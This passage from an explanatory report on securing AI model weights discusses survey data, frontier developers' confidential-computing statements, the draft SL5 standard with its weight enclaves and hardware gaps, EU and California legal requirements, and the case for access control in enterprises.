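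BCG asked security chiefs how AI adoption would affect their total cybersecurity spending over three to five years. One possible answer was that AI automation would offset part of the cost. The result therefore combines the cost of protecting AI with the savings from using it, and is weak evidence of either.

Thales's survey also found that 47% of sensitive cloud data is unencrypted, according to Channel Insider's *AI Now Top Risk as 47% of Cloud Data Unencrypted*. This is surprising because the large providers encrypt stored data by default. Respondents may have counted only encryption that their own company controls, or may not have known about the default. If they counted only their own encryption, the survey suggests that many companies let their provider manage the keys, and they may well do the same for model files.

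### Frontier developers and the SL5 standard

The developers of the most capable models have the strongest reasons to protect their weights, but they publish few details about how they do so. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most of these developers were finishing RAND's level SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced were starting on parts of SL4. Some were much further behind, and researchers still sometimes kept weights on laptops. Thiergart co-leads a task force that works with these companies, so the estimate is informed, but it is a year and a half old and outsiders cannot check it.

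| Developer | Public statements on protecting weights | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limits outgoing data; published a design for confidential inference with Pattern Labs | NVIDIA, Google TPU, AWS Trainium and Inferentia |
| OpenAI | Put confidential computing on accelerators first in a 2024 list of needed security measures; restricted access to research checkpoints in 2026 | NVIDIA, with AMD and Broadcom chips planned from 2026 |
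| Google DeepMind | Included TPUs with confidential computing at the top level of its 2024 safety framework | Mainly Google TPU |

All three companies publicly endorsed confidential computing well before all their hardware supported it. Google DeepMind is the clearest example, because Google makes the TPU itself and still didn't support confidential computing on it more than a year after the framework came out. None of the three has announced that it runs its best models only inside trusted execution environments.

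The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a March 2026 draft, sets out what protection against the most capable states would require. Thiergart's task force wrote it with help from staff at AI companies, including the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic. These contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It expects developers to need SL5 most when a model can fully automate AI research.

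The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", sealed groups of machines inside a network with no outside connections. Physical limits on bandwidth keep the weights from leaving, even if other defences fail. Any transfer above the limit must go on encrypted disks. This could make training one model across several sites impractical, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. For a model the size of Qwen's, a single full set of 16-bit updates is 794 GB. The task force raises the possibility of exchanging updates by disk once a day but calls the idea speculative.

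Current chips fall short of the draft in several ways:

- On NVIDIA's Blackwell, isolating GPU memory and verifying code depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment. An attack on the CPU can therefore undermine the GPU as well.
- Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what they protect against, while SL5 requires protection against tampering with the processor and its memory.
- The hardware can't stop a composition attack, in which an attacker combines approved operations to get the weights out. For example, one approved program might copy weights into a buffer and another might send the buffer's contents to a user.

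The draft describes two possible remedies for composition attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the CPU from the trusted part of the system and has the accelerator's firmware check the tasks and their order. Alternatively, a developer can merge many steps into a few large GPU programs and verify that no combination of them leaks the weights. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

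Adding a new security feature to a chip takes years, so developers would have to negotiate with manufacturers now to meet the date. The Institute for Security and Technology's draft *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current course, AI will probably automate AI research before SL5 exists. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

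### What the law requires

European law applies directly to only a few developers. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice.

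Under the code, providers should protect their weights from insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers they have reason to expect. This is close to RAND's SL3. Besides the register of copies and encryption of stored files, the code covers weights in use and mentions confidential computing as a suitable measure. It also includes intrusion detection on the provider's networks and devices, with a security team to follow up on alarms.

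California takes a lighter approach. A 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they keep unreleased weights from being altered or transferred without permission, but it lets them choose the measures.

Neither law requires an ordinary bank or hospital to encrypt a model it has fine-tuned. It may still have duties under privacy or financial rules, particularly if someone could extract personal data from the model.

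### Whether access control should come first

Most enterprises don't have secret weights of their own. They either rent a model through an interface, which leaves them no model file to encrypt, or run one that anybody can download. A company that runs a public model has little reason to keep the weights secret, but it should check that nobody has tampered with its copy.

Both kinds of company have other things to lose, such as customers' data and the credentials that their AI agents use. They should therefore first buy ordinary protections, including strong login checks, short-lived keys and tight limits on what each agent can reach. In Thales's 2026 survey, credential theft was the leading technique in attacks on cloud infrastructure, at 67%. IBM's 2025 report found that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI.

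The IBM figure is limited evidence that missing access controls cause these breaches. It covers only about 78 organisations (13% of 600), and the report doesn't compare them with organisations that had no such breach. If 90% of all companies lack these controls, a rate of 97% among victims would reveal little about the cause. A stronger argument for access control is that an intruder with the right credentials can get encrypted data decrypted.

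Companies that fine-tune a model on private records have more to protect, especially the adapter. But a company that runs the model in its own cloud account still controls who can log in and who can use the encryption keys. It can get much of the protection it needs by encrypting the adapter before upload, letting only one service account use the wrapping key, and triggering an alert when anyone else requests it. GPU confidential computing becomes worth its cost when the company also doesn't trust the cloud provider or the server's administrators.

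Developers such as Deepgram, which install private models on customers' servers, can't rely on access control, because the customer runs it. They have to choose between attested key release, a contract that the customer might break, and refusing the sale. Fortanix bases its sales pitch on this choice, and the pitch is sound as long as the developer treats the customer's physical access to the machine as a remaining risk. The tools also bring in revenue by letting developers sell to banks and hospitals that will not send their data to anyone else's servers.
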